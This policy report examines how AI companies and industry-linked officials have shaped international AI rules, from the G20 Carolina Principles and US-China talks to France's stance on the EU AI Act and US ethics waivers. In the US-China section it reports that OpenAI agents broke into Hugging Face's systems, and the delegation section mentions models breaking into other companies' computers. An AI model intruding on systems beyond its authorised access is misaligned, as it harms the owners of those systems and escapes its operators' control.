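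According to ICC's report, companies also worried that the convention would conflict with the EU's AI Act, and they followed the debate over Huderia, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If the convention had included Huderia, companies might have faced two different sets of risk assessments. The committee kept Huderia out of the convention. This suited industry, but governments had also raised doubts. Slovakia thought it would be problematic to make the method compulsory for private uses of AI, and several delegations wanted to know who would carry out the assessments.

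The final text is a compromise. Article 3 applies the convention in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each state must address the risks in line with the convention's purpose, and must declare whether it will apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". A government can therefore join without placing AI companies directly under those obligations.

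The wording is close enough to the American position to suggest that the United States influenced it, but there is no comparable evidence that companies influenced the United States.

The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention when it opened for signature in September 2024. It enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The organisation's current list of ratifications shows whether the convention can be cited as binding law.

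### Declarations at the AI summits

Governments have also issued non-binding declarations at a series of AI summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Company heads attended as guests of the host. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments separate from the governments' texts. The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026.

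A summit statement depends little on any one government. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The statement opposed concentration in the AI market, which the largest American companies had reason to dislike. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and complained about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

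Vance was openly defending those companies' interests, but this doesn't show that any of them had asked him to reject the statement. The British government said only that it signs what is in the national interest. One critic speculated that it was trying to please Trump and American investors. The other governments could go ahead without the two that refused, so a company could not have stopped the statement by persuading Washington to object. At Codex or in the biological weapons talks, one determined government could do much more to obstruct an agreement.

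### What AI company heads told the G7

On 17 June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, held a closed lunch with technology executives at Évian-les-Bains in France. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition without China to set rules and standards for AI. The guests also included executives of Meta, Salesforce and several smaller AI companies, among them Mistral and Cohere.

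The three apparently did not all ask for the same thing. According to an anonymous source, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to cooperate, without China, on controlled access to frontier models and on trade in chips. He also wanted them to work together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. According to OpenAI's own briefing, Sam Altman called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of risks. In his quoted remarks, he mentions neither American leadership nor the exclusion of China. PYMNTS reports no separate proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

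The companies had commercial reasons for some of these requests. Days earlier, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most powerful models, so an agreement among allies on access could have helped Anthropic win back customers. Common testing standards could also save developers from having to satisfy a different regulator in each country.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could play a leading role. The executives had direct access to the leaders of seven governments, which few business delegates get. The next big American initiative on AI rules came less than three months later and was quite different.

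### The Carolina Principles

On 1 and 2 September 2026, technology ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, hosted the meeting. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that all the members endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American proposal.

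Executives addressed the ministers as invited speakers, some by video. Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of SpaceX spoke on the first day, according to The Indian Express. Altman, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, were due to speak on the second day. Their wishes differed, as a comparison with the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows.

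| Executive | What he asked for | Closest wording in the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Governments should set up safety tests for AI systems | Support for real-world testing of feasibility or performance |
| Zuckerberg | No restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download | None |
| Musk | Less restrictive rules than the EU's, and new energy sources for data centres | Update rules that no longer suit the technology; nothing on energy |
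| Huang | Rules against actual harm only, with companies responsible for safety | Limit new rules to gaps in existing law; nothing on who is responsible for safety |

Huang came closest to getting what he wanted, but a government could follow the principles and still regulate a new risk that has not yet caused any harm. Hassabis got the least of what he asked for. The principles encourage testing mainly to get products to market sooner, and they contain no request for any government to check whether a model is dangerous.

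The ministers also issued a longer statement, which G20 (2026) published on the second day. In it, they encourage members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is the closest the statement comes to Hassabis's request. They also encourage access to "secure and trustworthy AI models". Zuckerberg could read that as support for open weights, but a company that sells access to a closed model could just as easily read it as support for its own product.

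Neither text creates the international forum Altman wanted in June. Both call on countries to make their own policies and preserve "national sovereignty" while allowing for international discussion. The texts also don't create anything like Amodei's coalition, which would have left out China, and China endorsed the principles. The United States could hardly have excluded a G20 member from a G20 meeting, but it chose to promote its approach there.

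Other passages favour business more clearly. Under the principles, governments should consider the drawbacks of delaying a new technology, consult companies on research priorities and use "industry-led standards" where relevant. In their statement, the ministers seek to end unnecessary requirements to store data locally and involuntary transfers of technology, both of which American technology companies have long opposed in trade talks. On copyright, where AI developers and artists disagree, the ministers mention both the need for consent and the exceptions to it, and leave the question to each country.

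### Did the speeches change the principles?

The executives' speeches probably did not affect the text. Kratsios told reporters on the afternoon of the first day, before Huang and Altman were due to speak, that China had already signed. Vance had also made much the same American case against regulation in Paris 19 months earlier. Companies may have influenced the administration before then, or commented on an early draft, but the speeches are not evidence of that. The administration may also have invited executives partly because it expected them to support its approach. The Star reported that Musk, Huang and Altman all supported it.

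News reports overstated the strength of the principles. The Star reported that they call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, and The Indian Express described an agreement to avoid entirely new regulations. The published text contains no request to avoid new regulatory bodies, and it allows new rules where existing law leaves a gap. It never mentions AI, only "emerging technologies", and it repeatedly adds "where appropriate".

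One possible explanation is that American officials overstated what the principles said. Another is that an earlier draft contained a ban that other governments removed. If so, this would be another case in which a government adopted a position that companies liked but failed to get all of it into the agreed text. Lutnick said that reaching agreement had taken an "enormous amount of work", which fits a change in wording, but only the drafts could confirm it.

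### Seventeen chief executives in Beijing

President Trump took a large group of company heads to Beijing as accompanying executives when he met President Xi Jinping in May 2026. According to an opinion article in Mint, there were 17, including Musk and Huang.

Reports differ on whether Altman was among them. The introduction to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) lists Altman, Huang and Tim Cook of Apple as expected guests at a White House dinner in September and adds that "the same executives" had been in Beijing. But the article's account of the May trip mentions only Huang, who joined late, and Cook. The claim about Altman may be an editing error. Without an official list or a report that places him at a particular event, it is safer not to count him.

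The two governments discussed working together on AI safety standards but signed nothing. The visit also produced no deal on chips, although Nvidia had an obvious interest in one.

### Why chip sales did not follow

The Trump administration had already given Nvidia much of what it needed by reversing a ban on selling China the H200, the company's second-tier AI chip. Stan reports that the administration cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in total. By July, an American trade official said very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

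The remaining obstacle was therefore in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent favoured a harder line on China and had reason to play down the lost sales, but his explanation fits the customs block. If China's government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, it has little reason to let in large numbers of better American ones. Companies may also have seen no point in ordering chips that customs would stop.

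Huang could not change that by travelling with Trump. The American trade representative said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. Even if they had, looser American controls would not have made China buy the chips. An executive on a delegation may have influence with his own president, but a sale also depends on the other government, and China had a competing industrial policy.

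American policy then became less favourable to Nvidia. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The exemption helps American cloud companies, but that alone does not show they asked for it.

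The administration was divided over selling chips to China. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Lutnick favoured sales, as Huang did, while Bessent was more hawkish. By then Huang had resigned from Nvidia during a scandal over possible Chinese spying, and Trump and Lutnick faced criticism for their relationship with him. Despite Huang's access to him, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

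### The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the incident channel

Xi visited Washington in September. Stan's article on the dinner says Altman, Huang and Cook were expected, but this does not prove they attended. The Star's *Tech, EV and aerospace executives likely to join Xi's US trip* (2026) reported that China planned to bring its own business leaders, although the article's sources thought the plans might be "more about optics" than concrete results.

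This time the governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The US calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". A White House fact sheet on a summit can therefore give only the US version of what was agreed.

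Officials had already discussed AI before the dinner. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials before the summit, and that the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The fact sheet does not define an "incident", so each government could decide for itself when it has something to report.

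The channel does not closely match what the company heads requested in June. Amodei wanted a coalition without China, although such a coalition could exist alongside an emergency line to Beijing. Altman's forum would have included many countries and set testing standards, but the channel does neither. Governments also had their own reasons to want a channel. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and a similar attack across a border could look like the work of a foreign state.

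Companies with unusually good access to Trump had also proposed slowing AI development, but they did not get his support. He said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kratsios added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Stan's article on the dinner reports that Beijing called the idea of a slowdown fearmongering.

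### Shenzhen in November and Miami in December

The White House had said the next exchange under the dialogue would happen by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the leaders' next meeting, which they held in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their public positions there were still far apart. Trump warned against regulation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

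Two days after the meeting, the results were still vague. Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ found no details of what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, but that agreement is not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In their reported comments, neither man mentioned a separate session of the dialogue or said the incident channel was working.

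Trump's promise of guardrails was a change from his earlier insistence that regulation would help China overtake the United States. KJZZ connects the announcement with a series of technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. The announcement also came a little over two weeks after midterm elections in which voters had shown their opposition to unrestricted building of data centres. AI companies had called for international rules, but either the outages or the elections could explain the change without any company influence. There is no agreed wording yet to compare with a company's request.

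Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, mainly to settle tariffs and their trade truce. The G20 leaders are also due to consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption there. The ministers' text has been public since September, so it will be easy to see any changes the leaders make and compare them with what companies have asked for.

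## Industry advisers inside governments that negotiate frontier AI rules

Diplomats negotiate from instructions, so a person who helps write them may have more influence than anyone on the delegation. An adviser in the capital can explain the problem to a minister, choose which options the minister sees, comment on other governments' drafts and suggest what the country should refuse. The head of delegation then presents the result as national policy, and the adviser is not named on any participant list.

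Investigators can trace an industry adviser's influence on a government's position as they would any other influence, through dated positions, meeting records and drafts. Financial disclosures show what the adviser stood to gain, which is a reason to look more closely but not evidence that the government changed its position. Governments seldom publish their negotiating instructions, so most cases rest on incomplete records. The 2023 negotiation of the EU's AI Act left more records than most.

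### France's position before Mistral

Governments bargained over the AI Act much as they would over a treaty. The member states agree on a common position in the Council of the EU, and the Council then negotiates with the European Parliament. By late 2023 the hardest question was what to require of models that people can use for many different tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Officials often called these general-purpose models foundation models.

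Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds frontier AI models, was founded in April 2023. Its co-founder Cédric O had advised President Macron and the prime minister, then served as France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing, he held his Mistral shares through his consulting firm and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024.

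There is little evidence of what France wanted before then. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), O told a technology conference in New York in 2022 that "we need more regulation", and that he would accept different rules in Europe and the United States. The group contrasts this with his later opposition to parts of the Act. But he spoke before ChatGPT's release, and the remark doesn't show whether he wanted the law to cover models themselves or only their uses.

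In December 2022 the Council agreed that some of the Act's high-risk requirements should extend to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk purposes, with the Commission to work out the details. France was part of the Council, but a compromise among 27 governments is weak evidence of France's own instructions, and the rules on models that caused the later dispute did not yet exist.

### Access in Paris and Berlin

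The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to put obligations on developers of foundation models. At the end of that month, about 150 European companies published an open letter, with Cédric O as one of its initiators, saying that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Mistral, then less than three months old, soon had a meeting with the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy.

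Macron also invited Mistral and another French AI company, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and heard the head of state announce something based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify the announcement, which may have been about funding or something else unrelated to the Act.

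O also sat on a committee that the prime minister had set up to advise the government on generative AI, alongside Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and people from Meta and Google. His committee seat and his Mistral shares made O an industry-origin official. France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions reports that his Mistral shares earned him €23 million, but it does not report a finding that he broke the restrictions.

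The German AI developer Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by the campaign group LobbyControl, the company argued that the EU AI Act should regulate applications of AI but not the models themselves. The German government later took the same position.

### The joint paper

The economy ministers of France, Germany and Italy met in Rome on 30 October 2023. France persuaded the other two to support its proposal, according to sources quoted in a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The report said the negotiations had gone smoothly until then. At a meeting of Council officials on 9 November, governments objected to any rules on foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a negotiating session two hours early as a result. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told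 IAPP that he would have given the law at most a 10% chance of passing at that moment.

Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper on 18 November. It proposed governing foundation models through a code of conduct instead of rules in the AI Act, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have to publish model cards, documents describing a model, and the governments saw the risk in the applications of AI rather than in the technology, as The Paypers summarised it.

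That last argument closely resembles Aleph Alpha's, but it also resembles the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which sorted AI systems by their use. The governments could therefore have taken it from the proposal rather than from the company.

France, Germany and Italy had leverage because the Council adopts such laws by qualified majority, and at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block one. The three countries together have nearly half the population, so they needed only one ally. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) judged that there would be no majority against them in the Council, but also reported that Parliament rejected their proposal.

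### What France gained and failed to gain

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a session of about 36 hours. The adopted Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

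| Question | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on models in the law itself | Yes | No, a code of conduct | Yes |
| Documentation | Required by law | Model cards under the code | Required by law |
| Work to reduce risks to people's rights | All foundation models | Left to rules on applications | Only models with systemic risk |

France failed in its main request, to keep rules on models out of the law. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that the obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act kept a code of practice, but as a way to show compliance with binding duties.

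The Act also has two tiers of obligations. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had criticised a tiered approach, and so had the main German and French business federations, in a letter that Table.Media reported the day before the joint paper appeared. The companies therefore failed to prevent either the rules or their tiered structure.

France did gain a much lighter burden for most developers. Corporate Europe Observatory says the negotiators deleted most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed, and that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in early 2024. Developers of openly available models below the threshold are also exempt from some documentation duties, which helped Mistral because it released models openly. But Parliament and the other governments had their own reasons to compromise, and the public record does not show which concession they made for France.

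Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's chief executive credited late improvements. Both remarks are consistent with successful lobbying, but also with chief executives reassuring investors about a law they could no longer change.

### Replies, and the industrial-policy explanation

In December 2023, the French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said that O and Mistral had influenced the government's position in order to weaken the Act, PYMNTS reported. Mistral denied at the time that it was lobbying to block regulation and called for rules on applications.

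O answered a similar suggestion under oath on 13 May 2026, telling the Assemblée nationale committee that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (one bit) and offering to send quotations to prove it. He said the original proposal was balanced and the problems began when the EU decided to regulate the technology itself. He thought a threshold based on computing power made no sense if the model's use was harmless. He added that Mistral had enough money to cope with the rules but that smaller companies might not.

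His defence is partly convincing. A minister who favoured regulating risky uses in 2022 could oppose regulating models in 2023 without contradicting himself. O also said he regretted the recent delay to the Act's high-risk rules, including rules that would bind his new company, which sells AI products for children's education. However, he said the provisions he had publicly criticised dated from September 2023, although Parliament had voted for obligations on models in June, the same month his open letter came out. He also told the committee that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation, but the Act only requires them to notify the Commission.

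The governments had their own motive for resisting the rules. They wanted European companies that could compete with American ones, and France and Germany openly argued that the proposals would hurt firms such as Mistral. Fortune (2023) described the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. A government with that aim might have resisted the rules even if O had never joined Mistral, although it would still have needed someone to tell it which rules would hurt its companies.

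Tech Policy Press describes a sudden U-turn by the three governments under pressure from national AI companies. The order of events supports this, since companies made their demands before the governments circulated their paper and had frequent meetings in between. "U-turn" may be too strong for France, whose earlier position on models is largely undocumented. France's instructions from the summer of 2023 would be the most useful evidence. If they accepted Parliament's obligations and the October instructions cited Mistral's objections, there would be a strong case that company pressure changed France's position.

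It is also uncertain whose interests Mistral represented. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the talks had taken "some months of work", so they overlapped with Mistral's campaign. Microsoft would have benefited from weaker rules, so French officials who thought they were helping a rival to the American companies may also have been helping Microsoft. The overlap doesn't show that Microsoft directed the lobbying.

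### The Americans who carried AI policy abroad

People from the technology industry have held posts in the Trump administration while the United States negotiated about AI. Others who handled the subject came from finance.

| Official | Earlier career | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist | White House AI adviser, December 2024 to March 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data | President's science adviser; co-host of the G20 technology ministers |
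| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI adviser until June 2026; member of the US delegation to the Paris summit |
| Scott Bessent | Hedge fund manager | Treasury Secretary; led AI talks with China |
| Jay Clayton | Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator | White House AI adviser since October 2026 |

Sacks had the best-documented financial interests. He is a partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded in 2017. As the White House's "AI and crypto czar", he helped negotiate the sale of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates in 2025. He also oversaw the loosening of limits on chip exports to China, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*.

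Unlike the members of the trade advisory committees, he served as a special government employee, so federal conflict-of-interest law barred him from working on matters that affected his own finances. The government can waive the ban if it finds the official's stake small enough that it is unlikely to affect the work.

Sacks received two such waivers. The one on digital assets, dated 5 March 2025, covered "any conflict of interest regarding particular matters of general applicability" in that industry, The Lever reported. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that by then he and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. The other waiver covered AI. *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, dates both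 waivers to March, though other accounts date the AI waiver to June. The investigation reports that the waivers called his remaining investments "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

Outsiders can't check that judgement. Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody could verify the facts in the crypto waiver, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The New York Times found that his public filings gave neither the value of his remaining holdings nor the dates of his sales, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. The filings also listed hundreds of companies as hardware or software businesses although they marketed themselves as AI companies. Sacks has rejected the newspaper's account.

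The missing dates matter because an official who sold his AI shares before working on chip exports had much less to gain from the decision than one who sold them afterwards. A waiver shows that the government knew about a conflict and accepted it, but not that the conflict affected any decision.

Special government employees may work no more than 130 days in a 12-month period. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking whether Sacks had exceeded the limit. Sacks stepped down in March 2026, saying his time in the post had ended, and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Krishnan, who had helped shape the administration's AI action plan, left at the end of June to start an outside AI policy institution, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

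### Who holds the post now

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI adviser and head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton represented Goldman Sachs and Barclays as a lawyer and later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, but has no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He is therefore not an official drawn from the AI industry.

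Some of his colleagues are closer to the industry, including Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a former Uber executive. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that the task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Sacks and Jensen Huang, who was then still running Nvidia, were not on the task force but continued to advise the president, according to Khaleej Times.

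### Industry ties or the president's policy?

The American position has changed little since Clayton, who does not have Sacks's financial ties, took over. This is rough evidence that those ties did not explain the position. On 19 September, Trump wrote that his government would not "hinder or stifle" the industry and that existing courts could deal with wrongdoing. Three days earlier, Sacks had said that developers should be liable for harm but that new federal rules were unnecessary, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says he will appoint new AI adviser without providing details* (2026). In a television interview that month, before he got the job, Clayton had also rejected a pause, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported.

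The similarity suggests that the president's policy explains the position better than any one adviser's investments. The evidence is weak, however, because Trump was unlikely to appoint someone who disagreed with him, and Sacks may have helped form the policy that Clayton inherited.

The timing of Sacks's appointment doesn't show whether he influenced policy either. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, five months before Trump appointed him. But Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco that June. Comparing policy before and after his appointment would miss any influence he had before it.

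The talks with China are also consistent with the explanation from presidential policy. Bessent led them and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, took part, LB.ua reported. Neither came from an AI company, although Kratsios did. His warning against "global governance" suited companies that wanted few rules, but it also repeated what Trump himself had said.

AI companies disagreed with the administration and with one another. Trump refused the slowdown that the heads of the largest American developers had called for in September, and Clayton said being first would make the country safer. Sacks supported the idea of a slowdown but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KUNR. His position is consistent with his opposition to new rules, since a company can slow down voluntarily.

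A "tie to industry" is too broad a category for the test because AI businesses have different interests. A venture capitalist who owns shares in start-ups may want cheap access to powerful models and few legal duties. A leading developer may prefer common rules that also bind its competitors, while a chip maker wants as many customers as possible. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. If he was acting on a financial interest, not every AI company shared it.

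The administration gave the developers one thing that suited them, a voluntary accord that several companies signed on 29 September. It provides for internal and external reviews of their work, and Trump called it "morally binding". A week earlier, Gold (2026) had written in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* that the administration's usual defence was that the leading labs could police themselves. The accord matches that policy, and it left the companies with no legal duty to slow down and no enforceable promises from their competitors.

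### Britain's technical recruits

The British government brought in people from AI companies mainly because it lacked technical staff. In June 2023 it chose Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had invested in dozens of AI companies, to lead a taskforce on frontier AI. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which is now called the AI Security Institute. Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. With these recruits, the government could test models itself instead of relying on the developers' descriptions.

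Not all the recruits could be expected to favour lighter regulation. Two months before his appointment, Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times urging governments to slow the race towards very powerful AI. The government made AI safety the theme of the Bletchley summit, but it had announced the summit within days of choosing him, so the two decisions may both have followed from an existing interest in the subject. Public records do not show that the recruits changed Britain's position on any clause.

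### What researchers have found about capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 paper by Wei, Ezell and two colleagues, defines regulatory capture more strictly than most critics do. Industry influence counts as capture only if it produces a policy outcome against the public interest, so a company has not captured anyone if it wins a sensible change or if its lobbying fails.

Researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, most of them in the United States. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

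| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| The industry's high status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, but most did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. The study predates the second Trump administration, so their views may have changed since. The table may also have prompted interviewees to name channels they would not have raised themselves. The interviewees proposed 14 different goals for regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when an outcome is against the public interest.

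In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach, compiling a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looking for them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 of the articles from a set collected by a group of researchers. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances across 89 of the articles.

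The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in 3% of the Reuters sample. Moves between government and industry appeared in 24% of the first set and 5% of the second. Six of the ten cases of such moves were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official still had a stake in a company while in office.

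Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list. This low initial agreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply. Some are also very broad. For instance, "Government adopting industry framing" counts as a mechanism of capture, but a government might use a company's argument because it already agreed with it.

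Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they state that their study does not measure how much of it occurs. Their count shows which kinds of conduct reporters describe. Under their method, O's move from the ministry to Mistral counts as an instance of capture regardless of how the negotiation ended. Wei and colleagues' definition would require showing that Mistral changed the Act and that the change harmed the public.

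## Deciding whom to seat on an AI delegation, and on what terms

A government preparing for talks on AI should work out what it needs to know before considering which companies to invite. It can then decide who could supply that knowledge, what role they should have, which texts they may read, whether they may speak and what they must disclose. Governments have written rules on these matters for food standards and telecommunications, and much of what those rules require would also work for AI.

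### What is missing, and who else knows it

Officials should list the specific questions they need answered, such as how long a developer usually takes to notice that its model has broken into another company's computers. They can put such a question to several people and compare the answers, whereas "we need AI expertise" is too vague a reason to give anyone a seat. Officials who are new to a subject may not know what to ask, so if companies and researchers keep raising problems that are not on the list, the officials should redo it before they choose a delegation.

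The best person to answer is often an official, who doesn't work for a company with a stake in the answer and may still be there for the next round of talks. But governments struggle to keep such people. In *Written Testimony of Grace Koh*, Koh (2026) told a Senate committee that American officials and industry experts work together on the country's positions for the World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments revise the treaty on the use of radio frequencies. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that manages the government's use of radio frequencies, reports that GAO listed retaining enough government employees who can negotiate as one of the challenges. A government has let its own expertise decline too far if its negotiators can't explain a technical position until a company has briefed them.

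University researchers and non-profit testing groups can fill some gaps and check what companies say. But some depend on company grants, or on access to models that a company can withdraw. Others have never seen how a developer handles an incident from the inside. If all of an independent expert's figures come from developers' own publications, the government still has no source for them other than the developers.

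### Whether the person needs a seat

A company may not need a seat on the delegation to provide information that only it has. The New Zealand Ministry for Primary Industries' *Attendance at Codex sessions* (2024) tells the head of delegation to consider whether outsiders' views are needed during the session itself, whether consultation or written comments beforehand would do instead, and how many outsiders a balanced delegation would require. The same three tests appear, in nearly the same words, in an American draft, the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *International Standard-Setting Activities, Codex Alimentarius Commission; Duties of United States Delegates* (1998). The draft also capped each delegation at 25 people, including officials, so every seat given to a company would have left one fewer for everyone else. Because the draft is nearly thirty years old, anyone borrowing from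 it should compare it with the U.S. Codex Office's current guidelines.

Written comments take little effort and leave a record. In a 2020 notice, the U.S. Codex Office promised that American delegates would take public comments into account. A domestic advisory committee allows more discussion. NTIA describes one, separate from the trade ITACs, that advises the State Department on telecommunications. It normally has one member per company, the public may attend its meetings, and the department may reject its advice. Both arrangements fail if officials ignore the opinions they collect, and outsiders can detect this only if the government says what it did with the advice.

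Seating a business representative makes sense when technical questions are likely to come up that the delegation must answer before it can consult experts at home. FAO's *Enhancing participation in Codex activities*, a training manual, describes how Peru did this in negotiations on a standard for fresh asparagus. An official from the export-promotion agency represented the country, and two people from exporters' associations gave technical advice. Peru won support for changes that helped its growers. The account draws on a case study co-written by someone at the same agency, but the division of work is sensible. It was an easy case, though, because the exporters and the government wanted the same thing.

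Governments can also choose the wrong delegates for political reasons. TIME reported that the White House removed at least four of about two dozen American delegates from an inter-American telecommunications meeting because they had supported John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign. Until then, industry experts who wanted to go had generally got a place. Publishing selection criteria, as FAO's manual recommends, would make such interference easier to spot, though it would not prevent it.

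### Which texts the person may see

A company engineer has to read a clause to judge whether it is workable, and may also need to see the definitions it relies on. FAO's manual goes further and recommends sending draft national positions to interested organisations before a Codex meeting, a practice that suits food standards better than security talks.

The most sensitive papers are the instructions and the fall-back positions, which state what the government would accept if it can't get what it wants. A company that knows the fall-back can lobby other governments to hold out for it. American trade advisers may read such papers, but an AI delegation could give business delegates only the clauses it wants their help with. If another government's first offer exactly matches the fall-back, the head of delegation should find out who had read the fall-back, since someone may have leaked it.

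### Whether the person may speak

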